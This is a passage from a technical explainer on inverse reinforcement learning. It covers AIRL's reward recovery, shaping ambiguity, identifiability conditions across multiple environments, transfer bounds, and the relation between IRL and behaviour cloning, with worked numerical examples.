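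D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / [exp f(s,a,s') + π(a | s)].

Kang points out that this last step does not strictly follow, because a true classifier for single transitions would have to account for every history that could lead to a given transition. The better justification is that the resulting training steps have the right form for maximum-causal-entropy IRL. Using single transitions is also more practical. When Fu and colleagues tried classifying whole trajectories, the estimates were so noisy that the method learned very poorly.

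Training then alternates. The learner runs the policy, adjusts f so that D separates the two sources better, and improves the policy using the reward

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a,s') − log π(a | s).

On average, the second term equals the policy's entropy, so the policy maximizes f plus a bonus for randomness, as a soft-optimal demonstrator does. A reward from late in training can be hard to reuse because it is fitted to the latest policy and has lost the signal that guided earlier policies. Fu and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing in samples from the previous 20 rounds.

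If training reaches an exact optimum, the policy matches the demonstrator and the discriminator's best output is D = ½. Then exp f = π_E(a | s), so f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. An unrestricted f is therefore the advantage, which is the entangled reward from the three-state example. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is a similar method without the π term in its discriminator. At the optimum, its discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, so it contains no reward to reuse.

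### What g and h recover

AIRL's remedy is to restrict the score to

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Here g is meant to be the reward, and h a shaping term that absorbs everything else. In a deterministic environment with a state-only reward r, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), which has the same form. So g = r and h = V is one solution, and the method recovers the reward if no other solution has a meaningfully different g.

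The three-state row has five possible transitions, and each gives an equation:

| Transition | Equation |
|---|---|
| A to A | g(A) + 0.9h(A) − h(A) = −0.81 |
| A to B | g(A) + 0.9h(B) − h(A) = 0 |
| B to A | g(B) + 0.9h(A) − h(B) = −1.71 |
| B to G | g(B) + 0.9h(G) − h(B) = 0 |
| G to G | g(G) + 0.9h(G) − h(G) = 0 |

Subtracting the equations for A from each other gives h(B) − h(A) = 0.9, and the equations for B give h(G) − h(A) = 1.9. These are the true differences in value. There are six unknowns and five equations, so one number stays free. Setting h(A) = 8.1 yields the true reward, 0 at A and B and 1 at G. Setting h(A) = 0 yields −0.81, −0.81 and 0.19. In every solution G pays exactly 1 more than the other two states, so a planner heads for G whichever way the actions work. (A flawless demonstrator would never go left, and its behaviour could not reveal these advantages. The occasional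 mistakes of a soft-optimal one do, and the same equations then hold with soft values.)

The free constant doesn't affect which policy is best as long as every policy runs for equally long. It can if the new environment has an exit that ends the run with no further reward. With h(A) = −5, the best plan from A is worth −5 under g, so the agent does better by taking the exit, which is worth 0.

Fu and colleagues prove more generally that g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the value function plus a constant. The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and satisfy a condition called decomposability, that the true reward depends only on the state, and that AIRL finds the optimal f.

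### The two theorems and decomposability

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" defines a learned reward as disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics, if the two rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. Under Theorem 5.1, a single environment is enough to learn a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics if the true reward r(s) is state-only, the environment's dynamics are decomposable, and IRL finds a state-only reward r'(s) with the same optimal policy as r under those dynamics.

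The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ only by shaping, so for some function Φ,

r'(s) − r(s) = γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

The left side is the same for every action in s, so the right side must be too. The expected value of Φ at the next state therefore can't depend on the action. If the dynamics are deterministic, Φ must be equal at all states the agent can reach from s in one step.

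Decomposability extends this equality to the whole environment. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. In the three-state row, A leads to A and B, while B leads to A and G, so all three are linked. Φ then has the same value in every state, so r' differs from r only by a constant.

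Conversely, Theorem 5.2 shows that if the true reward is state-only, a learned reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must also be state-only. The proof uses an example in which action a leads from state S to a good state with reward +1, action b leads from S to a bad state with reward −1, and both states lead back to S. A reward of +1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b produces the same behaviour. If the outcomes of the two actions are then swapped, an agent with this reward still chooses a and keeps returning to the bad state.

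The theorem is slightly too strong as worded, because it also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and a shaped reward written as a function of the current and next states is disentangled too. The theorem does hold for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If every action in a state has the same effect, a state-only reward makes the agent indifferent among them, so any preference must come from a reward that depends on the action.

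### A grid where recovery fails

Suppose a robot is on a grid coloured like a chessboard and must move to a neighbouring square at every step. Each move takes it to a square of the opposite colour. Squares of the same colour are linked to each other, but no white square is linked to a black one, so the grid isn't decomposable.

Cao and colleagues give the general form of the resulting ambiguity. Suppose we add c to the reward of every white square and subtract c/γ from every black one. A robot that starts on white gains c and then loses γ × c/γ = c one step later, and each later pair of steps cancels in the same way. A robot that starts on black loses c/γ, and its later gains and losses cancel. The route doesn't change these totals, so we can't recover c from the demonstrations.

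Suppose the charger is on a black square and gives a reward of 1 per visit, and the learner happens to choose c = 0.9. White squares then give 0.9, ordinary black squares −1 and the charger 0. This learned reward is state-only and reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour on the grid perfectly. But if the robot gains a "wait" action, it goes to the nearest white square, where waiting is worth 9 under the learned reward, and stays there without ever charging again.

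This would not have happened if the demonstrator could already wait on even one white square, because that square would then lead both to itself and to its black neighbours. Walls have the same effect if the robot stays where it is when it bumps into one, as in the corridor.

### Random outcomes and effort

According to Kang, AIRL's recovery result requires a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, a connected transition graph that the data covers, and training that reaches the exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

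When an action has several possible outcomes, the split form of f generally can't reach the optimum. At the optimum, f must equal log π_E(a | s), which doesn't depend on the next state, but the split form's γh(s') term changes with it. Fu and colleagues treat f as a one-sample estimate of the advantage in this case, which is a reasonable approximation but is no longer covered by the proof. Gleave and Toyer warn of a related problem in random environments, where maximizing entropy over whole trajectories favours actions with uncertain, possibly risky outcomes.

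Links between states are also too weak a condition when outcomes are random. Suppose "safe" leads to Z, while "gamble" leads to X or Y with equal odds, and no other action leads to X or Y. All three states are linked, but behaviour depends only on the average value of X and Y, so a learner could overrate X and underrate Y by the same amount and the agent's behaviour would not reveal the error. Cao and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the only action can lead to any state at random. Every state is linked, but the agent has no choices to make, so its behaviour gives no information about the reward.

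Their exact condition is that constants must be the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same for every action, in every state. This reduces to the linking condition if the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state has as many independent actions as possible next states. (Watching the same demonstrator under two sufficiently different dynamics can identify even an action-dependent reward, up to a constant.)

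State-only rewards also cannot represent some real preferences. If a person can walk or run from B to G and arrives in the same state either way, a state-only reward gives both actions the same value and predicts that the person will run half the time, so it does not fit someone who nearly always walks. Cao and colleagues test whether a policy fits a state-only reward by checking whether, for each state and action, the log-probability of the action relative to a reference action equals the difference in expected next value, scaled by γ and the noise level. This gives |A| × |S| equations in only |S| unknown values, so most observed policies fit no state-only reward. If the equations have no solution, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the values by least squares, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions as small as possible.

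If the state includes the last action, a state-only reward can include a fixed penalty for each action, because the penalty then depends only on the next state. If the penalty also depends on where the action is taken, the state must record the previous place as well. Two of these enlarged states are then linked only if they record the same previous place, so decomposability fails and the learner again has one unknown number for each original state.

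### Which optimizers and environments allow recovery

AIRL's recovery theorem assumes that training succeeds and does not specify which algorithm should improve the policy. In their transfer tests, Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimization and found that state-only rewards transferred much better than action-dependent ones. Several later groups replaced this algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and adds its own bonus for randomness, and reported poor transfer. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued that SAC caused the poor transfer. They recommended learning the reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only from fresh experience, and using SAC only to train the new policy.

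They tested every combination of the two algorithms, using either one to learn the reward and either one to train the new policy. The test covered five transfers. In three, a simulated point moved from a maze open on the right to one open on the left, or from each of two mazes to a more complicated one. In the other two, a four-legged "ant" had to run with disabled legs or with legs twice as long. The comparison also included BC, another IRL method called OPIRL, a random policy, and SAC trained on the true reward.

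Using PPO in AIRL to learn the reward and SAC to train the new policy gave the best results in all five transfers, close to SAC with the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC did poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. In the complicated maze, it made little difference which maze the reward came from. The good results also held for rewards saved at several points late in training. In four separate imitation tasks without transfer, however, AIRL learned faster with SAC than with PPO and came close to the demonstrator's score.

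With five random seeds per condition, the pattern deserves some trust, but the explanation is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues assume a demonstrator who maximizes reward alone and a learner whose model includes a randomness bonus. They prove that the recovered reward then contains an extra term,

γα E[log π(a' | s')],

where α is the size of the bonus and a' is the demonstrator's next action. The term depends on the old policy and dynamics. But it comes from the mismatch between demonstrator and model, and it would vanish for a soft-optimal demonstrator with the same bonus. They also say that Theorem 5.1 rests on the ordinary value equation, whereas Fu and colleagues' proof uses the soft one. And PPO doesn't remove the bonus, because AIRL's own training reward, f − log π, already contains it. SAC adds a second bonus on top.

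*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), a follow-up with two of the same authors, reports the same five transfers and the same pattern but attributes the pattern to noisy training. It argues that algorithms that learn from old experience must reweight it by the ratio of the current policy's action probabilities to the old policy's. This ratio averages 1 but varies whenever the policies differ, which makes each update noisier. SAC as usually implemented doesn't use such ratios, so this explanation is also incomplete, though the practical advice may still be right.

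Both papers also replace decomposability with a condition on the matrix P of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy:

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where I is the identity matrix. It says that constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value always equals their current value. The follow-up calls the condition necessary and sufficient for recovery when γ is close to 1. Neither half of that claim holds up. The chessboard grid satisfies the condition whenever the robot can get from any square to any other, and recovery fails there.

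*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the opposite error in its example against decomposability. The example has two absorbing states and a middle state that leads to each of the three states with probability 1/3. The rank is 1 rather than 2, so the paper concludes that recovery is impossible. That conclusion is wrong if the middle state has three actions with deterministic outcomes, because the three states are then linked and the reward is recoverable up to a constant. If the middle state has one action with a random outcome, recovery does fail. P is the same in both cases because it averages over actions, and the information about rewards lies in the differences between actions.

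Zhang and colleagues also argue that large environments nearly always satisfy the rank condition. They draw each row of P at random from all possible distributions over next states. One singular value of P − I is then zero, and the rest approach 1 as the number of states grows, so the matrix is far from losing any more rank. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree. But in such an environment the agent can jump from any state to any other, whereas in a maze it can only step to a neighbouring cell. Zhang and colleagues do allow for obstacles, but only in a small share of the rows. For a random walk along a corridor of 100 cells that stays put when it hits an end wall, the smallest non-zero singular value is 1 − cos(π/100), about 0.0005, so the matrix is much closer to losing more rank.

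### A simplicity prior, but not sparsity

With n states and k actions, a general reward has nk numbers and a state-only reward has n. The restriction to state-only rewards is therefore a strict simplicity prior that gives zero probability to every reward that depends on the action. It does not favor any state-only reward over another, so the reward may still have a different, arbitrary number in each of a million states.

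Sparsity depends on how many reward entries are non-zero, regardless of which states or actions they belong to. In the three-state row, a reward table with one entry for each state and action has six entries. The true reward has two non-zero entries, since both actions at G give a reward of 1, so its L1 norm is 2. A table that gives a reward of 1 only for choosing "right" at B also makes "always right" the best policy, but its norm is 1, so a learner that minimizes the norm would choose it. After the swap, "right" at B leads to A and "left" at A leads back, so a planner using this table moves between A and B forever, receiving a reward of 1 every second step. The state-only restriction rules out this table because it rewards only one of the two actions at B.

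Sparsity can help where the state-only restriction is not enough. On the chessboard grid, any non-zero c puts a non-zero reward on nearly every square, so minimizing an L1 penalty would give c = 0 and recover the single charger. This works only because the true reward is sparse. Fu and colleagues also combined two kinds of simplicity in their simulated control tasks, perhaps unintentionally. Their g was linear as well as state-only, while h was a two-layer neural network. Good transfer in those tasks therefore supports the combination, not the state-only restriction alone.

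The restriction can also mislead if the demonstrator's true reward isn't state-only. Suppose the agent in the row simply likes choosing "right", and the recording stops whenever it reaches G. A state-only reward that favours G fits this record, because the record omits the one state where the two actions have the same effect. After the swap, the state-only learner predicts that the agent will choose "left" and go to G. But the agent keeps choosing "right", as BC predicts.

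## What the proofs say about transfer to new dynamics

A state-only learner can mistake an agent's preference for choosing "right" for a preference about states, but watching the agent again after swapping where its actions lead exposes the mistake. Observing a demonstrator in a second environment can therefore replace an assumption about its reward. Proofs now establish fairly exactly when this works and what a learner can still rely on with only one environment.

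### What one environment leaves free

Cao and colleagues describe every reward that fits a soft-optimal demonstrator in a single environment. Suppose the learner knows the policy π, the dynamics P, the discount factor γ and the noise level σ. For any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward under which π is soft-optimal and v is its value function:

r(s,a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s' | s,a) v(s').

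The policy contains no information about v. The learner recovers the true reward if it sets v to the demonstrator's true values, and the logarithm of the old policy if it sets v to zero. Kang traces this result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for discrete-choice models in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends it to continuous states and actions.

The formula also shows how much harm the ambiguity can do once the dynamics change. If the learner's v is wrong by w(s), its reward is wrong by w(s) − γ Σ P(s' | s,a) w(s'), which is harmless shaping under the old dynamics. Under new dynamics P', we can split the same error into a shaping term for P', which is also harmless, and a remainder:

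γ Σ_s' [P'(s' | s,a) − P(s' | s,a)] w(s').

The remainder is large only if the dynamics have changed a lot and the learner is badly wrong about the values of the states affected. In cell 3 of the corridor, "right" led to a cell worth 9 before the wire swap and leads to one worth 7.29 after it. The misleading reward table has w equal to minus the true values, so it overrates "right" by 0.9 × (9 − 7.29) = 1.539 and underrates "left" by the same amount.

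A deadline can remove the ambiguity without a second environment. With one step left, a demonstrator cares only about the immediate reward and any bonus for its final state. With two steps left, it also cares about what the next state offers. Comparing its choices at different times can therefore separate immediate from future rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that these comparisons identify the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the learner knows the final bonus, and the possible paths are varied enough. In the corridor, the possible paths for five-step runs from cell 1 are varied enough.

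### A second environment

Suppose the same demonstrator, with the same reward, acts in a second environment that has the same states and actions but different dynamics. Each environment gives a formula for the reward that contains its own unknown value function. Setting the two formulas equal gives |S| × |A| linear equations in 2|S| unknown values. Cao and colleagues showed that these equations determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough, but their condition is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation on the two sets of dynamics:

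rank [E − γ₁P₁, E − γ₂P₂] = 2|S| − 1.

The matrix has one row for each state-action pair. E copies the value of a state to each of its actions, and P₁ and P₂ average the values of the next states. Full rank would be 2|S|, but adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so the rank is at most 2|S| − 1 for any pair of environments. Rolland and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient.

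The condition fails when the two environments share an ambiguity. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the learner can't identify the reward if one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same shaping function.

The corridor before and after the wire swap passes the test. Let w₁ and w₂ be potentials that produce the same change in reward, and let R and L be the cells that "right" and "left" originally led to from s. Then

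w₁(s) − γw₁(R) = w₂(s) − γw₂(L) and w₁(s) − γw₁(L) = w₂(s) − γw₂(R).

Adding the equations shows that w₁ − w₂ in each cell equals γ times the average of that difference over R and L. Since γ is below 1, the difference must be zero everywhere, so the two potentials are equal and each equation requires w(R) = w(L). In cell 1, the wall keeps the robot in place when it tries to go left, so w is the same in cells 1 and 2. Repeating this along the corridor shows that w is the same in all five cells. The rank is therefore 9, as required, so watching the robot before and after the swap reveals even an action-dependent reward up to a constant.

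Other changes reveal much less. Rewiring the direction buttons on the chessboard grid doesn't help, because every move still leads to a square of the other colour. Adding one wall to a large maze changes the outcome of only two moves, and both involve the same two squares. If the discount factor stays the same, any potential that is equal on those two squares remains undetectable, so nearly all of the original ambiguity remains. Identifying an unrestricted reward requires dynamics that differ almost everywhere.

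Rolland and colleagues tested changes of this broad kind. They drew 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair reached the required rank of 35. They also recovered an action-dependent reward, up to a constant, using two 10×10 grid environments that differed only in how often a move went astray (40% of the time in one and 20% in the other).

### Variables nobody controls

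Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward cannot be identified, however many environments the learner sees, if the state contains an exogenous variable, one that evolves independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state. For example, an office worker whose thermostat is locked may have strong feelings about the temperature but cannot change it. Adding any function of the temperature to the worker's reward leaves every choice the same, so the learner cannot recover that part of the reward from the worker's behavior.

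This ambiguity is harmless as long as the thermostat stays locked, so a reward can transfer to a particular new environment without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the first two environments will produce the right policy in a third if and only if watching the demonstrator in the third would add no information about the reward.

One experiment used a grid where a random wind pushes the agent around. There were 400 states, one for each combination of 100 squares and four wind directions. Demonstrators under different wind patterns never revealed the full reward, and those after the fourth added no information about it. The recovered reward still gave the right policy under a wind pattern that nobody had demonstrated in.

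A standard model of business investment, in which a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates beyond its control, gave a similar result. Two environments with different amounts of fluctuation gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 required for identification. The learner could still predict the firm's behaviour in a third environment where the random shocks to productivity were at least 15 times as large.

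### Finite data and nearly parallel environments

These results assume that the learner knows each demonstrator's exact choice probabilities. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the rank condition can be almost useless if the learner has to estimate these probabilities.

Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and the demonstrator earns 1 per step in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the demonstrator does, so its choices reveal nothing about the reward. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that choosing action 0 in state 0 raises it by β. The two environments together satisfy the rank condition for every β above zero.

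With β = 0.04, γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the demonstrator chooses action 0 in state 0 about 49.1% of the time. A demonstrator with exactly the opposite reward would choose it about 50.9% of the time. A learner needs a few thousand observations of that choice to tell the two rewards apart, and with fewer it may well infer the opposite reward. Both demonstrations look almost optimal under the opposite reward. But in a new environment where the agent's action in one state fully determines the next state, planning with the opposite reward loses about 4.81 in discounted value.

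Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of the angle between the two environments' sets of shaping terms. The shaping terms of one environment form a flat subspace of the space of all rewards, with one dimension per state. Demonstrations from that environment confine the reward to a slab parallel to this subspace, and more data make the slab thinner. With two environments, the reward must lie where their slabs overlap. This overlap is small when the slabs cross at a wide angle, but when they are nearly parallel it is long and contains rewards far from the true one.

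Principal angles measure the separation between two subspaces in many dimensions. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already used. The first angle between two environments is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

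Suppose each of the two demonstrators is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. Then for any new dynamics whatever, the loss from planning with that reward is at most

ε̂ / [ηκ sin²(θ₂/2)],

where η and κ are positive constants that depend on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound four times as large.

The constants are discouraging. For the usual soft-optimal demonstrator, the multiplier on ε̂ includes the factor

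|A|^(2+H) exp(2RH/σ), with H = 1/(1 − γ),

where R is the largest possible reward. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and R = σ = 1, this factor alone is about 2 × 10¹². It grows as σ shrinks, because a demonstrator who rarely errs reveals little about the actions it avoids. The bound covers the worst case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how far it can be improved. For now the theorem is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

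They also prove a result for a single demonstrator in an environment P₀. If the new dynamics are P, the loss is at most

(2/η) max{2ε̂/κ, D² sin² θ_max(P₀, P)}.

Here θ_max is the largest principal angle between the two environments, which is small if their dynamics are similar. D is the greatest distance between any two rewards in the reward class. More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but not the other term. A simplicity prior can reduce that term by excluding rewards, which shrinks D, but the guarantee holds only if the true reward is still in the class.

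Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the two-demonstrator theorem in a windy grid. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. The learner then used the inferred reward to plan under a south wind, and in a windless grid where the actions were reassigned to different directions. Stronger wind widened the angle between the demonstrators' environments and improved transfer in both tests.

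### Demonstrators who never err

A strictly optimal demonstrator reveals which action is best in each state but not by how much, so the data give inequalities instead of equations. Ng and Russell characterized the set of rewards that satisfy all these inequalities, now called the feasible set. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that guarantees like theirs will be hard to obtain in this setting without a smaller reward class or other assumptions about the feasible set.

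Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study state-only rewards in this setting. Each new environment adds inequalities that shrink the set of feasible rewards. No experiment can determine the reward's scale or zero point, but a learner who can choose any dynamics can determine everything else with few environments.

Their method first finds the best and worst states. It pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay or switch to the other state in the pair, which eliminates half the candidates at a time. For each remaining state, the learner offers a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. The learner can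 adjust α for all states at once, so for d states and a precision of ε it needs only on the order of log(d/ε) environments.

Amin and Singh also ran a more realistic test, in which the learner could only put up walls in a 10×10 grid. One random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. This should suit Ng and Russell's linear program, which prefers sparse rewards. Yet with a single maze, its largest error on any square was more than 5, even with the best maze and penalty out of the many combinations tried. The same preference for sparsity gave an error of 0.97 after 25 randomly generated mazes, and 0.27 when the learner chose each maze to rule out as many remaining rewards as possible. (Villin and colleagues' active IRL takes up this idea of choosing environments.)

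The true reward was sparse, so the prior was correct but too weak to make up for the missing observations. As with the wet floor, a small reward may never change the agent's route in one maze. The test measured errors in the reward itself, and the loss in a new maze could be smaller.

### Averaging over the rewards that fit

If more environments aren't available, the learner has to choose a policy despite the ambiguity. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes three existing approaches. Many methods pick any reward that fits, which is risky. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, which can be too cautious and is hard to compute. Bayesian methods minimize the average loss. Since a policy's value is linear in the reward, this amounts to planning with the average of the rewards that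 fit.

Taking an average requires a prior over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir proposed one that treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that even this prior can favour some policies over others before the learner has seen any behaviour.

For example, suppose an agent in room X can stay there or move permanently to room Y, where it has two actions that both keep it in Y. Each of the four state-action pairs has a reward drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.9. In Y, the agent always takes the action with the higher reward, which averages 1/3, while the reward for staying in X averages 0. Moving is therefore the better choice in 65% of draws. A learner with this prior assigns a higher probability to moving than to staying, simply because Y has two actions that keep the agent there and X has only one.

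Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by bounding the values and advantages that a reward produces, instead of the reward itself. Every deterministic policy then has the same prior weight. For soft-optimal demonstrators, all policies that give every action at least some minimum probability have equal weight. For a strictly optimal demonstrator, the average of the rewards that fit the demonstrator's behavior is 1 for the demonstrated action in a visited state and 0 for any other action there. For a soft-optimal demonstrator who can reach every state, the average is log π(a | s).

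So the neutral average is the reward that only stores the old policy. In the corridor, the robot started in cell 3 and never visited cells 1 and 2. For a strictly optimal demonstrator, Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm gives unvisited states a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions, here 0.5. After the wire swap, a planner with this reward presses "right" in cell 3, earns 1 and lands in cell 2. It then presses "left", earns 0.5 and returns to cell 3, and it repeats this loop forever without charging.

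Their simulations show the same tendency. In a 10×10 grid with all the direction buttons reversed, the planned policy tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the states where the demonstrator had taken them. This may be reasonable if the learner knows nothing else. But someone who expects the robot to head for the charger after the swap already believes that it values places more than button presses. A state-only prior expresses this belief. And although the new prior treats all policies equally under the old dynamics, it may favour some under the new ones.

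### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

Estimation errors remain even after the learner has settled the ambiguity. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study how these errors carry over into the new environment. They first fix the average reward that a chosen policy earns in each state. Rawat and Rust note that knowing a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state is enough to identify the reward exactly.

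The usual approach estimates a reward from the demonstrations, then holds it fixed while computing values in the new environment. If the estimate doesn't quite satisfy the equations for the old environment, the misfit affects the reward and therefore the new values. Hao and colleagues' coupled method solves the equations for both environments together. Near the solution, this works like a correction that calculates how the remaining misfit would change the reward and approximately cancels that change. Errors in the estimated dynamics affect both methods.

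They compared the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight treatment combinations. The new environment differed from the old one in its dynamics and discount factor. The learner had 2,500 demonstration episodes from the old environment and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the new one. The table gives the squared error in the estimated state values and the regret (suboptimality) of the learned policy.

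| Noise level in the new environment | Value error, sequential | Value error, coupled | Regret, sequential | Regret, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.38 | 6.74 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.77 | 6.33 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.60 | 2.87 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

The coupled method cut the value error by a factor of 8 to 12 but the regret by only 1% to 4%. Errors that raise the value of every action in a state equally don't affect which action is best, so large improvements in value estimates can have little effect on decisions. Large differences in reward error can also have little effect. At the lowest noise level, a variant of the coupled method had a reward error of 18.62, against 5.63 for the sequential method, yet both had a regret of 0.168.

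Transfer depends on how far the learned reward is from the true one after removing the new environment's shaping terms. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss by the square of this distance, up to a constant. Reproducing behaviour in the old environment depends only on differences beyond the old environment's shaping terms. This follows from the shaping result above, which they credit to Cao and colleagues and Skalse and colleagues.

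The sepsis test doesn't check the normalization, which sets the reward for giving no treatment. If withholding treatment has drawbacks that vary between patients and the normalization omits them, both methods will estimate the wrong reward.

### When variety or an assumption is enough

Suppose the demonstrator is soft-optimal and its choice probabilities are known. One environment is then enough for transfer to any dynamics if the reward class contains the true reward and no two rewards in the class differ by a non-constant shaping term of that environment. State-only rewards meet the second condition in any deterministic environment that satisfies AIRL's linking condition. Linear rewards meet it if no non-constant linear combination of the features is a shaping term.

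Observing behaviour in a second environment can replace the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Rolland and colleagues prove this for two demonstrators with the same reward and dynamics but different, known discount factors. From their behaviour, a learner can identify any reward, including one that depends on actions, under exactly the same condition on the dynamics that lets it identify a state-only reward from one demonstrator.

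Observing the demonstrator in a second environment can also reveal a false assumption. If the agent that likes choosing "right" keeps doing so after the wire swap, no state-only reward fits its behavior in both environments. If no reward of any kind fits, either the demonstrator's reward differed between the environments or the model of its mistakes is wrong. Applying a prior to one environment often can't reveal either problem.

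The choice between them depends on how much the dynamics will change. If they will change only slightly, one environment and a bounded reward class may be enough. If they could change in any way, the learner needs either a correct restriction or demonstrations from environments at a wide angle to each other, with enough data from each. Neither several similar environments nor a mild preference for sparsity is a good substitute.

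Sometimes identifying the reward requires both multiple environments and a restriction on the reward's form. In Rolland and colleagues' model of a firm's investment, no number of environments could identify an unrestricted reward, because the firm had no control over productivity. They then limited the reward to a weighted sum of three features: the firm's output, its remaining capital and its new investment. No weighted sum of these features depends on productivity alone, and two environments were enough to recover the weights exactly. However, they took the features from the formula that had generated the firm's reward, and a researcher studying a real firm would have to guess that formula.

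## When a small set of candidate rewards should beat copying actions

Inferring a reward can be worthwhile even if the environment never changes, because a learner that considers only a few candidate rewards may need fewer demonstrations than one that copies actions, as behaviour cloning (BC) does. Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019) noted in *Understanding the Relation Between Maximum-Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Behaviour Cloning* that recent IRL methods could learn from very few demonstrations, where BC often fails, and that comparing the algorithms directly did little to explain why. They generalized AIRL into a family of methods so they could compare objectives instead. IRL with no restriction on the reward includes BC as a special case, and a later proof extends this to restricted classes of policies and limited data.

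### Copying as a form of IRL

The proof is in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour published in May 2026. Suppose each demonstration lasts T steps and the learner knows the dynamics. For a candidate reward r, let J*(r) be the highest expected total of reward plus randomness bonus that any policy can achieve. Entropy-regularized IRL picks the reward in its class that minimizes

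J*(r) − (average total of r in the demonstrations).

Apart from a constant, this is how far the demonstrator seems to fall short of the best possible behaviour under r. BC instead picks a policy p from a class of policies to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible.

Now turn each policy in BC's class into a reward, r(s,a) = σ log p(a | s). This is the reward that merely stores a policy: every state has a soft value of zero, and the soft-optimal policy is p itself. J*(r) is therefore zero, and what remains of the IRL objective is

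−σ × (average over demonstrations of Σ_t log p(a_t | s_t)),

which is BC's objective multiplied by σ. The two methods choose the same policy from the same data, however few the demonstrations and whatever the dynamics.

The dynamics affect this kind of IRL only through J*(r), which is zero for every reward in the class. A learner that allows all these rewards therefore gains nothing from knowing the dynamics. To do better than BC, it needs a reward class in which the dynamics help determine which policy each reward implies.

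The equivalence also holds in reverse when dynamics are deterministic. Each reward in a class has a soft-optimal policy, and fitting those policies to the data by maximum likelihood gives the same answer as entropy-regularized IRL. With random dynamics, the two agree only when data are unlimited, because the demonstrator's luck affects IRL but not maximum likelihood. If a gamble happened to pay off unusually often in the data, the average total of r used by IRL is too high, while the likelihood depends only on the demonstrator's choices. Maximum likelihood should therefore need less data in random environments, but its objective is generally not convex, so an algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves open whether any method is both data-efficient and practical to compute when dynamics are random.

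### How fast each method learns

The same paper analyzes linear rewards with d features, assuming that the dynamics are deterministic and that some reward in the class explains the demonstrator exactly. It proves that the mismatch between the learner's and the demonstrator's trajectories then shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Mismatch here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give to the demonstrator's trajectories. Earlier guarantees for IRL shrank only in proportion to 1/√n. At the new rate, cutting the mismatch to a tenth takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred. A matching lower bound shows that no method can estimate the reward weights at a faster rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

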